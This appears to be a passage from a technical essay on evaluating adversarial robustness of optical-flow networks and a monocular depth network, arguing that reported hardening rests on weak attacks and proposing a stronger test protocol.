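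The five networks were the standard versions of FlowNet2, SpyNet, PWC-Net, RAFT and GMA. Schmalfuss and colleagues did not run PCFA on any of the hardened networks of Schrodi and colleagues, who had tested them only with I-FGSM and the related MI-FGSM. The claim that adversarial fine-tuning makes flow networks robust therefore depends on attacks that PCFA has outperformed on standard networks.

PCFA's limit makes a direct test easy to set up. It scales the L2 size by the number n of color values in the two images, and for any perturbation

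$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i^2}\ \le\ \max_i|\delta_i|$$

Any perturbation that changes no value by more than 0.02 is within a PCFA limit of 0.02. If RAFT, fine-tuned at an L-infinity limit of 0.02, withstood a strong PCFA attack at 0.02, it would therefore very likely withstand the smaller set of perturbations it was trained on. If it failed, the tester would have to repeat the attack with the change to each value capped at 0.02, because PCFA may have used larger changes that the training never covered.

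### A test that would settle the matter

A conclusive test of the hardened depth networks needs no new method, only a wider search and a better reference:

1. **Networks.** Take the original Monodepth2, a copy fine-tuned on clean stereo pairs, and three hardened copies from separate training runs, to show how much the results vary by chance.
2. **Patterns.** Allow changes to a tenth of the car's pixels, a connected patch of the same area, and changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel. Optimize each pattern on one set of scenes and measure it on another, with cars that the training didn't include.
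3. **Objectives.** Run separate attacks that make the car look farther away, make it look closer, and maximize the absolute error against its true distance.
4. **Search.** Use ten random starts, and also start from the best patterns for the other networks. Double the number of steps until the error rises by less than 5 percent, and keep the most harmful pattern.
5. **Attack without gradients.** Run BadPart on the patch with at least 300,000 queries. If it does more damage than the search with gradients, improve that search and repeat it.
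6. **Scoring.** Report the error against the car's true distance, with and without the pattern, and the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25, separately for each distance and viewing angle.

With 100 steps, 12 scenes per step and ten starts, one pattern takes 12,000 forward and backward passes, far less computation than a BadPart run. For flow, the same plan applies to RAFT fine-tuned on attacks and to a control fine-tuned on the same clean pairs, with PCFA replacing I-FGSM and end-point error as the patch objective.

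The wider search should test the reported error of 0.25 m for the black SUV with a tenth of the pixels altered. If the worst pattern it finds keeps the error below about 0.5 m, the hardening works for that car, and tests on the unseen cars would show how far it extends. If the error rises to several meters, most of the reported gain came from using attacks that stopped too early.
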